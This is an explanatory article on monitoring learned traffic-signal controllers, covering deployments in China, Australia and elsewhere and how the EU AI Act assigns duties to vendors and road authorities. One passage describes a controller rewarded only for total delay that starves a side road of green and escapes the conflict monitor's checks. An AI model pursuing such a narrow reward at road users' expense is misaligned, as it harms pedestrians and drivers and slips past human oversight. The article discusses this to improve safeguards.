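# Oversight of AI-controlled road networks: who monitors the learned controller, and with what evidence

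## How learned traffic controllers work and who is involved

A learned traffic controller sets traffic signals or motorway speed limits using a decision rule that comes from training, on recorded data or in simulation, whereas engineers wrote the rules for older systems themselves. Some cities have started using learned controllers at junctions. The newspaper reporter 周 (2026) wrote in *上海公安通过科技赋能精细分配通行资源* that the Shanghai traffic police had one running at 360 junctions at the end of 2025, and that its successor covered more than 1,800 a year later. Someone has to check that such a system keeps people safe and does what the road authority, the public body legally responsible for operating the roads, wants. How hard this is to check depends on what the system controls, what equipment sits between it and the lamps, and who can see which records.

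### Inside the junction

Traffic signals give turns to streams of traffic that need the same part of a junction. Engineers call a road leading into the junction an approach, and each direction a vehicle can take from it a movement. Movements that can safely run together form a phase. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of the obstacles to using learned signal control on real streets, describes the whole job as dividing green time between phases. (North American engineers often give each movement its own phase number, from one to eight, and speak of running compatible pairs of phases.) One full round of the phases is a cycle, which typically takes a minute or two. Where junctions are close together, engineers also choose an offset, the delay between the start of green at one junction and at the next, so that a group of cars reaches successive junctions on green.

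Two timings protect people when the lights change. Minimum green is the shortest time a phase can stay green, set to give drivers time to react and move off. Clearance time is the interval between the end of one green and the start of a conflicting one, made up of the yellow and usually a second or two of red in every direction. A late driver can collide with an early one in the middle of the junction if the clearance time is too short, while a longer one than necessary keeps traffic waiting at an empty junction.

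Detectors register the vehicles and people at a junction. The oldest common type is a loop of wire in the road surface that senses metal above it. Cameras, radar and LiDAR (ranging by laser) can also pick out pedestrians and cyclists. The detectors send signals to a roadside cabinet, which holds the controller, the switches that power the lamps, and a separate safety device called the conflict monitor. A data link connects the cabinet to a control centre, where staff watch video and alarms, load new timings and can take over a junction by hand.

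### From timetable to policy

Fixed-time control follows signal plans for different hours and days, which engineers worked out from past traffic counts. Vehicle-actuated control adds detectors and written rules that keep the green while cars are still arriving and end it when a gap appears or the green reaches its maximum length. Adaptive control keeps adjusting the timings to observed or predicted traffic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) names SCATS and SCOOT as the widely used examples. Both use traffic-flow models and detector data to change cycle lengths, offsets and each phase's share of green. A learned controller is also adaptive, but it learns its control rule in training instead of following one that engineers wrote.

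Most research on learned signals uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. At each step the software receives a *state*, a set of numbers describing the junction, such as the queue in each lane and the current phase. It picks an *action*, such as which phase to run next, and then gets a *reward*, a number that scores the result, such as minus the total delay. Over thousands of simulated hours, training adjusts a *policy*, the mapping from states to actions, to make the total reward over time as large as possible. The total matters because a choice that clears one queue now may cause a worse one a minute later. Chen and colleagues write the trained policy as a function π, so the controller's decision at time *t* is π applied to the state at time *t*.

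In the controller that Kwesiga and colleagues built, the state is the number of vehicles in each lane and how long each current green has lasted. The action is a choice among eight compatible pairs of phases. Before each choice, ordinary code blocks any pair that the minimum greens and clearance times don't allow at that moment, so the trained part can't select it. The reward is minus the sum of every vehicle's delay, each divided by a maximum expected delay of 300 seconds. Neither the state nor the reward has a term for pedestrians. In a simulation of an invented four-way junction, the controller cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the movement, compared with a well-tuned actuated controller.

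In 2022 Chen and colleagues knew of no reinforcement-learning signal controller in use on a real street. Learned systems have since come into use, though partly through other training methods. The first version of Shanghai's system, which the police call a congestion-control model, learned from more than 6,000 sets of labelled traffic scenes with questions and answers, according to the *IT Times* journalist 潘 (2026), in *AI“接管”红绿灯,平均车速提升12.9%*. Its developers also condensed the experience of traffic officers into a short list of tactics for it to choose from. So when a vendor describes a product as "AI", it is worth asking whether training produced the part that recognises vehicles, the part that allocates green time, or both.

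### Three degrees of authority

A learned system has the least authority when it only gives advice. Google Research's *Green Light* infers a junction's existing signal timings from driving data, models how traffic moves through the junction, and sends suggested changes to the city, whose engineers review and approve them. Vancouver's pilot of the programme started on 17 July 2026 and runs to the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*. Boston had 114 junctions in the programme by May 2025, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). This arrangement is the easiest to check because it produces an ordinary timing plan that an engineer has approved.

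In the middle, a system chooses among plans that people have approved, or adjusts them within a range. The system in Beijing's Haidian district is probably an example. 北京日报's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that in June 2026 it was running at 19 junctions, where it lengthened the green light for congested traffic by 1 to 15 seconds without human intervention. The same software can generate about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds, and the newspaper does not explain who, if anyone, vets them. If nobody does, Haidian belongs in the next group. In a more modest trial in South Australia, AI detection counts the people waiting to cross and lengthens a walk signal that typically lasts five seconds, according to South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport's *Smart technology trial to save commuters time and money*. The detector may be the only part that is learned, with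 a simple written rule converting the count into seconds.

At the strongest degree, the system commands the signals or speed signs itself, as a learned controller does with speed limits on Interstate 24 in Tennessee. Shanghai's model does this too, although the official English account leaves it unclear. Shanghai Observer's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) reports that the model generates "optimal solutions" at 360 junctions, which could also describe a system that only advises. According to 潘, the model monitors camera images for spillback, meaning a queue that reaches back into a junction and blocks the cross traffic. It then picks one of four tactics: hold back the incoming flow, make no change, release some of the queue and then hold, or hold and then release. The command goes through the city's signal platform to the roadside controller, with no human step. At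 the January 2026 press conference, which 杨 (2026) covered, police put the time to raise an alarm at 5 to 10 seconds, down from 5 to 10 minutes. A new signal plan used to take one or two weeks to reach the street and now arrives in real time.

That speed makes accurate recognition very important. Early versions reported a jam when cars had only stopped for pedestrians. Police said the alarms were 96.7 per cent accurate after retraining. If that is the share of alarms that are correct, about one in thirty is still false, and no officer checks it before the signals change.

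The same Shanghai system also works as an adviser. For a junction beside Changhai Hospital, the model proposed a tidal lane, which changes direction with demand, and the police put it in place. 新华社's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026) describes the system's 2026 successor as an "agent". The agent proposes signal timings, as well as lane changes and regrouped signals across whole districts. Around the Wujiaochang shopping area, it diagnosed the congestion and recommended remedies, and 周 reports that the traffic police then drew up the signal plan. The functions of a system like this have to be classified separately, because a single label would be wrong for some of them.

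The planned trial in Moreton Bay, north of Brisbane, would give the controller more of the moment-to-moment choice than Shanghai's four tactics do, but at a far smaller scale. The City of Moreton Bay's *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026), published on 6 July, describes a trial at one junction in the suburb of Petrie, with installation due later in the year. New hardware will replace the existing controller and manage each movement separately, with no fixed sequence or grouping. iTnews' *City of Moreton Bay to trial object detection and AI* reports that four cameras and two LiDAR sensors will feed the new hardware, that the old loops will stay in use, and that the trial at this first site will last 12 months. According to WhichCar, the vendor is SWARCO, an Austrian company whose system already operates in Denmark.

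The mayor attributes the trial's signal decisions to "both AI and advanced algorithms", which could equally describe a trained policy or a trained camera system feeding a conventional optimiser. The council is also shortening the all-red interval while it changes the controller, though it says safe margins remain. If delays fall or near-misses rise at Petrie, a simple before-and-after comparison will not show which change was responsible.

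### What the conflict monitor catches

A conflict monitor works the same way however much authority the learned controller has. It measures the voltages sent to the lamps and compares them with a stored table of movements that may be green together. If two crossing movements show green at once for more than a fraction of a second, the monitor cuts the controller off and puts the junction into a safe state, usually flashing lights. Many modern units also react to a missing yellow or a failed red lamp. These checks do not depend on how the controller reached its decision, so the monitor protects against a badly trained model just as it does against a wiring fault.

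This protection is narrow. Suppose a controller is rewarded only for reducing the total number of seconds lost. Holding two cars on a side road for four minutes adds 480 vehicle-seconds of delay, but if that spares thirty cars on the main road twenty seconds each, it saves 600, so the hold improves the controller's reward. The two drivers may well decide that the signal is broken and go through on red. The monitor would not detect a fault, because no conflicting greens appeared. Mirjalili (2026), in *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, points out more broadly that somebody has to decide whose time counts, and gives the example of a school junction at 8:30 in the morning with cars, a bus, a cyclist and children all waiting.

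The monitor also misses poor coordination between junctions, since each one covers a single junction. Before the changes at Wujiaochang, drivers turning left out of Zhengtong Road reached the next signal just as it went red. The short stretch between the two junctions filled up, and the queue backed up into the first. This can happen without crossing greens at either junction. The monitor doesn't check the inputs either. If a camera misses a cyclist, the cyclist can be left waiting through cycle after cycle while the signals show no electrical fault. 新京报's *AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), a commentary on AI signal control at 62 junctions in Beijing's Chaoyang district, warns of this dependence on sensors and network links and asks for a plan for people to take over. Motorways have no crossing greens to detect, and a sign there can be working correctly while showing a high speed limit just upstream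 of a standing queue.

### Who can observe what

Different organisations hold the records needed to detect those problems. The table shows which organisation usually holds which records, though contracts and laws can change this. In the European Union, some of these organisations also have formal legal roles.

| Party | What it can normally observe | What it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, which develops or supplies the controller | The model, its training data, simulation results, software versions, often a live data feed | Crash reports, complaints, anything outside sensor range |
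| Integrator, which connects the controller to cabinets, detectors and central software | Wiring, settings, faults during installation | How training went; behaviour after handover |
| Road authority | Signal logs, approved limits and plans, complaints, crash records | The inside of the model |
| Control-centre operator | Live video, alarms, the operator's own interventions | Why the controller chose an action; slow trends |
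| Road-safety or AI regulator | Documents and incident reports that it can demand | Day-to-day operation |
| Independent evaluator | Public data, and whatever the other parties agree to share | Everything else |

In practice, one organisation often holds several of these roles. In Shanghai the traffic police developed the system, operate it and announce its results, though the speed figures come from a navigation company's data. 杨 reports that average speed at the 360 junctions rose from 21.87 to 24.53 kilometres an hour and gives the gain as 12.9 per cent, but those two speeds give a gain of 12.2 per cent. The difference may not be an error, since averaging each junction's percentage gain would give a different number from comparing the two averages, but confirming this would take junction-by-junction data. With Green Light, by contrast, Google Research infers cycle lengths and green times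 from the movement of vehicles, while the city has the actual settings and can compare the two.

Even with complete records, an inspector of a learned controller has no written standard for what the correct action was, whereas older systems supply one. If a fixed-time plan gives the main road 34 seconds of green at 8:15, the inspector only has to check that the log shows 34 seconds. An actuated controller has no such timetable, but an engineer can apply its written rules to the detector record to find the green that should have followed. With a learned policy, feeding the recorded state back into the same network will give the same action again, provided any random choice is switched off. This proves that the right software was running, but not whether the side road should have had its green a minute earlier. Good results in one test are not enough to judge the policy either. Kwesiga and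 colleagues found that a policy trained on one pattern of traffic did well on similar patterns and got worse on very different ones. The standard for judging the policy has to come from outside it, from limits that people set beforehand and from measurements of what road users experienced.

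## Deciding whether the EU AI Act treats the controller as high-risk

In the European Union, some of those outside limits come from the AI Act, the 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Its detailed duties on matters such as documentation and human oversight apply only to high-risk AI systems, so the controller must be classified before a vendor or road authority can know its duties. The provider, usually the vendor, must classify the system before selling it or putting it into service. The classification depends on one line in an annex, a definition that the EU changed in July 2026, and draft guidance that predates the change.

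### Road traffic and the safety component

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone AI system high-risk. Point 2 covers AI systems intended for use as safety components in managing and operating road traffic, along with critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Controlling signals and motorway speed signs is clearly part of operating road traffic, so the classification depends almost entirely on whether the controller is a "safety component".

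A component meets the definition in Article 3(14) if it has a safety function or if its failure or malfunction may endanger people or property. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July, kept both routes and defined a safety function as an intended purpose of preventing or reducing risks to people or property. It also inserted Article 6(1a), which excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation and service efficiency. This seems to cover most signal controllers, since vendors sell them to cut delay. But Article 6(1b), also new, overrides the exclusion for any system "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety". ERTICO, a European public-private partnership for intelligent transport, mentions the exclusion but not the override in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI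 enters into force*.

The provider sets the intended purpose in its marketing as well as in the manual. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes "promotional or sales materials and statements". A vendor that promises fewer crashes in its brochure therefore helps to give its optimiser a safety function.

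Recital 55 in the Act's preamble, as given in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, describes safety components as directly protecting infrastructure, people or property but "not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in data centres. Read literally, this would exclude a controller that chooses every green, because the lights need something to choose the greens. The Act would then apply less the more a junction relied on the software, which can't be what anyone wanted. A recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it. Even on the literal reading, a learned controller isn't necessary at a junction with a working fallback plan, because the junction can run without it.

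Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a safety component from high-risk status if it only does one of four limited jobs: a narrow procedural task, improving the result of finished human work, detecting patterns in past decisions, or preparing for an assessment. Systems that profile individuals don't qualify. Traffic control rarely fits any of the four. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, makes the general point that a system which directly protects infrastructure does more than these jobs allow.

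A provider that uses Article 6(3) to take its system out of the high-risk class has to document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. A provider that decides its product is not a safety component appears to have neither duty, so a road authority that wants to read the reasoning will have to ask for it.

### The Commission's draft and its examples

The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May. It is not binding, but Jones Day, another law firm, expects national authorities to rely on it (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*). The Commission has apparently not adopted a final version. In September, its page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, still referred to draft guidelines and gave the same road-traffic examples as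 in May. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026.

The European Commission's draft adds the condition that a traffic system is high-risk only if the road authority or other operator is a "critical entity", meaning that a member state has formally identified it as critical under a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. Identical software could then be high-risk in a capital whose operator is designated but not in the next town. The condition looks open to challenge because the text of point 2, though headed "critical infrastructure", applies the word "critical" to digital infrastructure and not to road traffic. The Commission also accepts that an operator may keep its designation secret from suppliers,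 and suggests that such an operator require high-risk compliance in its tender without giving the reason.

Even when the operator is designated, the Commission expects the system to have a direct protective function. It lists six such functions, including detecting dangerous situations, limiting physical harm and supervising another safety system, and excludes systems that only inform or optimise.

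Two of the examples the Commission places in scope concern traffic signals. One system monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly. The other, an intelligent traffic control system, exchanges data with road users, gives some of them priority and can tell them how long a red light will last. The Commission reasons that the second system prevents collisions between crossing flows, and that a malfunction could cause gridlock, obstruct ambulances and make accidents at busy junctions more likely. A platform that analyses live data to optimise flow but "does not directly trigger changes" in traffic management is out of scope. So is software that predicts when infrastructure will need maintenance, because it is one precaution among several and the road can operate safely without it.

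The Commission's examples don't fit together very well. One reason it gives for excluding the analytics platform is that traffic systems can function without it. Yet it includes a detector of heavy loads on weak bridges, and treats the fact that traffic systems can function without the detector as a sign that it is an added safety component, "comparable to an emergency button". It also includes a real-time translation tool for control-centre staff, though the tool protects people much less directly than a signal controller does. A provider should therefore argue from the definition first and use the closest example only as support.

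### Advisory software and direct control

Software that recommends timings to an engineer, as Google's Green Light does, resembles the out-of-scope analytics platform and is probably not high-risk. Its output doesn't itself change anything on the street, and a bad recommendation is still an ordinary timing plan that an engineer can check. The engineer's approval alone doesn't exempt the software, because the European Commission says explicitly that a system's class depends on what the system is for and that human involvement doesn't change it.

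Small differences can decide whether a system is in scope, as the electricity examples on the European Commission's page show. Anomaly detection that supports decisions about grid stability is in scope, while anomaly detection that a human operator then checks is not. If a regulator decided that a timing adviser was a safety component, Article 6(3) would be unlikely to exempt it from high-risk status. The Commission thinks a system that produces a specific recommendation plays a decisive role, so its work is more than preparation. A timing plan that differs materially from the engineer's own also does more than improve the engineer's plan.

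This reasoning holds only if engineers actually review the plans they approve. No engineer could review plans as fast as the Haidian software can generate them, and a European product that put such plans into operation without review would belong in the same category as the direct controllers.

A trained policy that changes the green lights itself matches the Commission's example of adjusting traffic lights almost exactly, so it is high-risk if the operator is a critical entity. None of the four exemptions applies, because choosing the next green light is the decision itself, and the software isn't refining an earlier decision made by a person. A vendor also can't separate the camera model from the signal policy and call each of them minor, because the Commission assesses AI modules that jointly produce a result as one system.

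Learned speed limits are probably easier to classify than signals when the operator uses them to slow drivers before they reach a queue, because that is a safety purpose. A detector that only lengthens a walk signal, as in the South Australian trial, is harder to classify. If it misses someone, that person still gets the ordinary walk time, so the failure adds little danger. But a vendor that advertised the detector as protection for slow walkers would be giving it a safety function.

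### The optimiser behind a conflict monitor

An optimiser is hard to classify when it chooses green signals within limits set by engineers and a conflict monitor in the cabinet can cut it off. Its purpose is to reduce delay, and other equipment protects road users, but a failure could still hurt someone.

The best argument for leaving the controller out of the high-risk class comes from the traffic-management industry. TM2.0, a platform of 42 public and private organisations, makes it in a 2023 position paper, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*. The argument rests on a system's *functional space*, the set of actions it can carry out, which people define in advance. TM2.0's example is software that recommends speed limits, with a fixed rule that discards anything outside 20 to 50 kilometres an hour. The software can never put 130 on a sign, however opaque its model is. By extension, if people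 have checked that every action in the functional space is safe, a poor choice among them can't cause an obvious danger.

TM2.0 applies this to adaptive signals and rates the same kind of AI differently depending on the equipment. Safety criticality is low on safety-validated equipment, which can't give crossing traffic green at the same time, and high where there is no built-in safety mechanism, because the software could turn any combination of lamps green. TM2.0 later asked the EU's AI Office, in an open letter published by ERTICO, for guidelines that separate advisory tools from autonomous systems with safety-critical effects.

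Parts of the draft support this position. The European Commission tells assessors to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, and a conflict monitor is a backup against simultaneous green lights for crossing traffic. Jones Day reads the draft's chapter on infrastructure as excluding systems that are dangerous only when they malfunction.

That narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the Act, and the European Commission takes a different view in its chapter on AI inside regulated products. Software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance is meant to improve efficiency, but the Commission treats it as a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure could lead to carbon monoxide, explosion or fire. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, since its failure leaves people cold or with a larger bill. Annex III covers systems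 "intended to be used" as safety components, but the Act uses the same phrase for regulated products, where the Commission still applies this failure test. The argument that nobody intends a failure therefore gives the narrow reading little support. Since July, Article 6(1b) has made the test even harder to avoid. The Commission also relies on the consequences of malfunction to explain why its road-user priority system is in scope.

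So the optimiser's class should depend on which failures remain once the limits and the monitor have done their work, and on whether those failures endanger anyone. The Commission's chapter on products gives some help with the second part. Failure includes wrong outputs, timing errors and drift. The danger has to be more than a theoretical possibility, and inconvenience doesn't count. Applied to a junction, the analysis might look like this:

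| Failure of the optimiser | Does the conflict monitor stop it? | Do fixed limits stop it? | Danger if nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing movements get green together | Yes | Usually | Collision |
| A green ends before drivers can react | Usually not | Yes, with an enforced minimum green | Sudden braking, late entry into the junction |
| A side road or crossing waits for many minutes | No | Only with a maximum waiting time | People go on red |
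| A queue fills the next junction or a motorway exit | No | Only if the limits take account of queues | Blocked ambulances, rear-end collisions |
| Average delay rises by ten seconds | No | No | None, only inconvenience |

TM2.0's argument is weakest for the middle rows, as its own example of speed signs shows. It rates adaptive speed limits as medium risk because signs reading 110, 30, 110 and 30 in succession would cause accidents, even though each limit is permissible by itself. Signals have the same problem, since a series of lawful greens can still leave a crossing waiting too long or overfill a junction. A functional space that lists permitted lamp states but has no rule about waiting times or queues doesn't prevent this.

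Assuming a designated operator, it is safer under the present text to treat the optimiser as high-risk unless the provider can show that rules outside the learned part cover every dangerous row. A provider could probably show this for a single junction with a guaranteed pedestrian phase, a maximum wait and a queue detector that triggers the fallback plan. It would be much harder for an optimiser running fifty junctions around a hospital and a motorway exit. Wrongly assuming that the optimiser is not high-risk is the worse mistake, because the authority may find after a crash that nobody kept the records, whereas an authority that errs on the side of caution only pays for paperwork it didn't need.

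### Dates, and systems already on the street

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that harmonised standards, the technical specifications that allow a provider to presume it complies, were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note its staff keep up to date.

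Under Article 111(2), the high-risk duties apply to a controller already in use by the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble to the European Union amendment, this grace period depends on when the vendor first supplied that type and model. If one unit was lawfully on the market before the starting date, the vendor can keep selling identical units without new certification. A city could therefore buy a controller in 2028 and still benefit from the grace period, provided the design is unchanged from 2027.

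Most road authorities are public bodies, however, and a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald puts an end date on their grace period: high-risk systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design has changed. A private motorway operator with an unchanged system has no such deadline. The 2024 Act already contained the 2030 date, but the briefing predates the amendment's formal adoption, and the date does not appear in the amendment's preamble, which covers the grace period. An authority should therefore check Article 111(2) of the consolidated Act before writing the date into a contract.

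With a learned controller, it may be hard to tell whether the design has changed. Retraining the policy every few months changes how the junction behaves, even if the cabinet and the structure of the network stay the same. The preamble refers only to "any significant change to the design" and doesn't discuss retraining. A new reward function or a new pedestrian input looks like a design change, while routine retraining on recent traffic is less clearly one. An authority relying on the grace period needs a version history from the vendor, showing when the vendor first supplied the model and what it has changed since.

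## Dividing duties between vendor, road authority and regulator in the EU

If a controller is high-risk, the AI Act divides responsibility for its safety between the provider, normally the vendor, and the deployer, normally the road authority. The provider must build a system that people can check, and must keep checking it after the sale. The deployer must follow the manual, monitor the controller, and stop using it if it becomes dangerous. A regulator can inspect both, but nobody outside the vendor has to approve the controller before it goes into use. Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, which includes the July 2026 amendments, is fairly clear about most of this, though a few provisions fit traffic signals badly.

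### The vendor's duties

Under Article 9, the vendor must identify the risks that the controller poses in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and repeat this process for as long as the system is in use. It must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible before it relies on warnings in the manual. If traffic on a side road might wait too long, for example, the vendor could program a maximum wait. It must test the controller before selling it, against metrics and probability thresholds that it set beforehand. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable people. This would be a problem for a controller that ignores pedestrians, like the one Kwesiga and colleagues built.

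Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and to take account of the place where the system will run. Article 42 presumes that a system meets the last of these requirements if the vendor trained and tested it on data reflecting that place, so a vendor selling to Lyon has a good reason to use traffic data from Lyon. Article 10 doesn't settle whether simulated traffic counts as training data. A vendor that trained its policy entirely in simulation could argue that it doesn't, but the quality rules would still apply to its test data.

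The vendor must also look for harmful bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as they constantly do in traffic signal control. If a controller gives a side street little green time, drivers start to avoid the street, the detectors count fewer cars, and after the next round of training the controller may give the street even less. Article 15 requires vendors to address such feedback loops in systems that keep learning after the sale.

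The vendor must write two main documents. Article 11 requires it to complete the technical documentation before the sale, and Article 18 requires it to keep that documentation available to regulators for ten years. Article 13 requires instructions for use, which go to the road authority. These must state the accuracy the vendor measured, the conditions that could reduce it, the foreseeable dangers, and how to collect and read the logs.

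Article 12 of the AI Act requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life, including events that help reveal a danger. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't specify whether a traffic controller's log must include the detector readings, the chosen phase or the software version, so a vendor could claim compliance even if its log lacked the data needed to reconstruct a bad decision.

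Article 14 requires a design that lets staff follow what the controller is doing, notice when it goes wrong, override it, and stop it in a safe state. At a junction, the safe state would normally be the fallback plan or flashing lights, because unlit signals are dangerous.

Article 15 also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy is easy to define for a camera that counts cyclists, but harder for a controller that chooses which signal turns green next, because that choice has no agreed right answer. The Act leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. Until those benchmarks exist, the vendor chooses the metric and declares its own results.

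Article 17 also requires a written quality management system that covers design, testing, data and changes to the product, and sets out who is responsible for each. After the sale, Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on the controller's performance under a monitoring plan. The amending regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union replaced a planned binding template for that plan with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the high-risk rules start to apply. Much of the useful data, such as complaints and crash records, belongs to the road authority, and Article 72 refers only to data that deployers "may" provide.

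A vendor often buys parts of the system, such as the camera software, from a supplier. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement in which the supplier promises the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply.

### The road authority's duties

The deployer's duties, mostly in Article 26, are much shorter. The road authority must use the controller according to its instructions and assign its supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An operator who can see that a junction is failing but needs a manager's permission to intervene arguably lacks that authority. Article 4 also requires providers and deployers of AI systems of any risk class to support their staff's understanding of AI. The July amendment softened this duty, so organisations no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of knowledge.

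Road authorities usually own the loops and cameras, so they are also responsible for some of the data. Article 26(4) requires a deployer to ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If a loop stops registering bicycles after resurfacing, the authority has to deal with that even if the vendor's software is working correctly.

Article 26(5) requires the authority to monitor the controller. If the authority has reason to think that using the controller as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend it and tell the vendor or distributor, and the regulator, without undue delay. Serious incidents require separate reports. "Risk" here has its meaning from EU product-safety law, which is a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. An ordinary traffic jam wouldn't qualify, but repeated queues across a level crossing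 probably would. The Act doesn't mention a fallback plan, but the authority needs to keep one up to date because it can't safely suspend the controller without one that works.

The vendor and the road authority must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The six-month minimum is too short to compare one winter with the next, since records from January could be deleted by August. The words "under their control" are also unclear when an outside company hosts the logs, because the vendor and the authority could each say that the other controls them. An authority should settle how long the logs are kept and who controls them before it signs a contract.

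It is less clear whether the authority has to tell road users about the controller. Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when a system makes decisions "related to natural persons". Signal decisions normally concern streams of traffic, which suggests no notice is due. A system that recognises individual vehicles and gives some priority fits that wording more closely.

### Who audits the controller before use

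The vendor itself assesses whether its road controller complies with the EU's AI Act. Article 43(2) requires providers of critical-infrastructure systems to use a procedure called internal control. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page on its AI Act help desk, confirms that this procedure doesn't involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Under Annex VI, the vendor checks its quality system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking.

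A traffic vendor may assess its own system even where no harmonised standard exists, whereas a biometrics vendor may do so only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. A traffic vendor also cannot get official approval from a notified body, because road traffic is not among the categories for which bodies can apply for notified status. The Official Journal of the European Union lists these categories, which include biometrics and several kinds of regulated product, in a new Annex XIV.

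A vendor that assesses its own product has a financial reason to pass it. It also judges the product against terms like "appropriate" and "acceptable", using metrics it chose. The road authority can't easily correct for this, because the AI Act entitles it to the instructions but not to the technical documentation. If the vendor overlooked pedestrians in its risk analysis, the first outsider to notice might be someone investigating an injury.

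Regulators may inspect the vendor's documentation at any time in the next ten years. That prospect should discourage outright fabrication, but the Act sets no timetable for inspections, and a full evaluation under Article 79 begins only when the regulator has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk. Anyone can complain under Article 85, which could supply that reason, but someone who waits too long at a crossing every morning is unlikely to know that a trained policy is responsible.

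Liability gives the vendor another reason to be honest. Signing the declaration makes the vendor responsible for compliance, and a crash could lead to claims for compensation. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a compliance summary for education companies, gives the maximum fine for most breaches as 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, so a signal company with a turnover of 20 million euros would face a fine of at most 600,000 euros. That is a significant sum, but it may not be a strong deterrent when a contract for a whole city is at stake.

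The best argument for self-assessment is that there may not be enough qualified assessors. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to this category, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. National assessment arrangements are already late, according to the preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union. Assessors who understand both machine learning and signal timing are probably even scarcer. A compulsory audit today might mean a long wait, or a reviewer with no experience of signal timing.

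This is a decent reason not to require an outside audit of every controller yet, but it gives an individual road authority little reason to skip one. The Act doesn't stop a city from making an independent assessment a condition of purchase. The city probably should do so for a controller that commands signals directly, since the legal procedure won't provide one.

### Two exceptions for critical infrastructure

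Article 27 requires most public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, but it exempts systems in the critical-infrastructure category, including traffic control. The assessment would have described which groups the system affects, what harm it could do them, and how they can complain. Those are sensible questions about a controller that could move delay from drivers to pedestrians or push traffic into another neighbourhood, and an authority can still answer them voluntarily. The exemption doesn't affect data-protection law, which may still require an impact assessment for cameras that record identifiable people.

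Registration rules also differ for critical infrastructure. Providers and public deployers normally enter high-risk systems in an EU database, but Article 49(5) requires critical infrastructure systems to be registered "at national level". It doesn't specify who must register them or whether the public can read the entries. Systems exempted under Article 6(3) go into the EU database, which is largely public, so a vendor that accepts the high-risk label may disclose less publicly than one that claims an exemption.

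Article 26(8) forbids a public authority to use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database, but Article 49 keeps high-risk traffic controllers out of that database. Taken literally, the two provisions would prevent public road authorities from using any such controller. Article 26(8) also refers to the registration duties in Article 49, so the sensible reading is that the national register replaces the database for these controllers. An authority should ask for written proof of the national entry before switching the controller on.

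### When a city becomes the provider

A road authority can take on the vendor's duties by changing the system it bought. Suppose a city buys a controller for forty junctions. The vendor assessed it as a system for reducing vehicle delay, and its documentation provides for monthly retraining on new traffic counts with the same reward. If the retraining stays within that description, the city remains a deployer, because under Article 43(4) changes to a learning system are not substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment.

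A year later, the city's own engineers add pedestrian waiting time to the reward, retrain the policy and install it. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider's assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose. The new reward very probably qualifies, because the performance figures in the manual describe the old policy and nobody has analysed how the new one trades drivers' time against pedestrians'. The controller still sets the lights, so it is still high-risk, and Article 25(1)(b) makes the city its provider.

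As a provider, the city must now prepare its own risk analysis and technical documentation, run a quality management system, assess the modified controller, sign the declaration and monitor the results. It also keeps all its duties as deployer. The vendor is no longer the provider of that system, but it has to help. Since July, Article 25(2) has specified that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and technical access for testing. A vendor that refuses can now be fined.

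Perversely, this means that a city that improves its signals for pedestrians takes on far more work than one that leaves them alone. The easiest solution is to have the vendor make the change, because the vendor then stays the provider and has to repeat the assessment itself.

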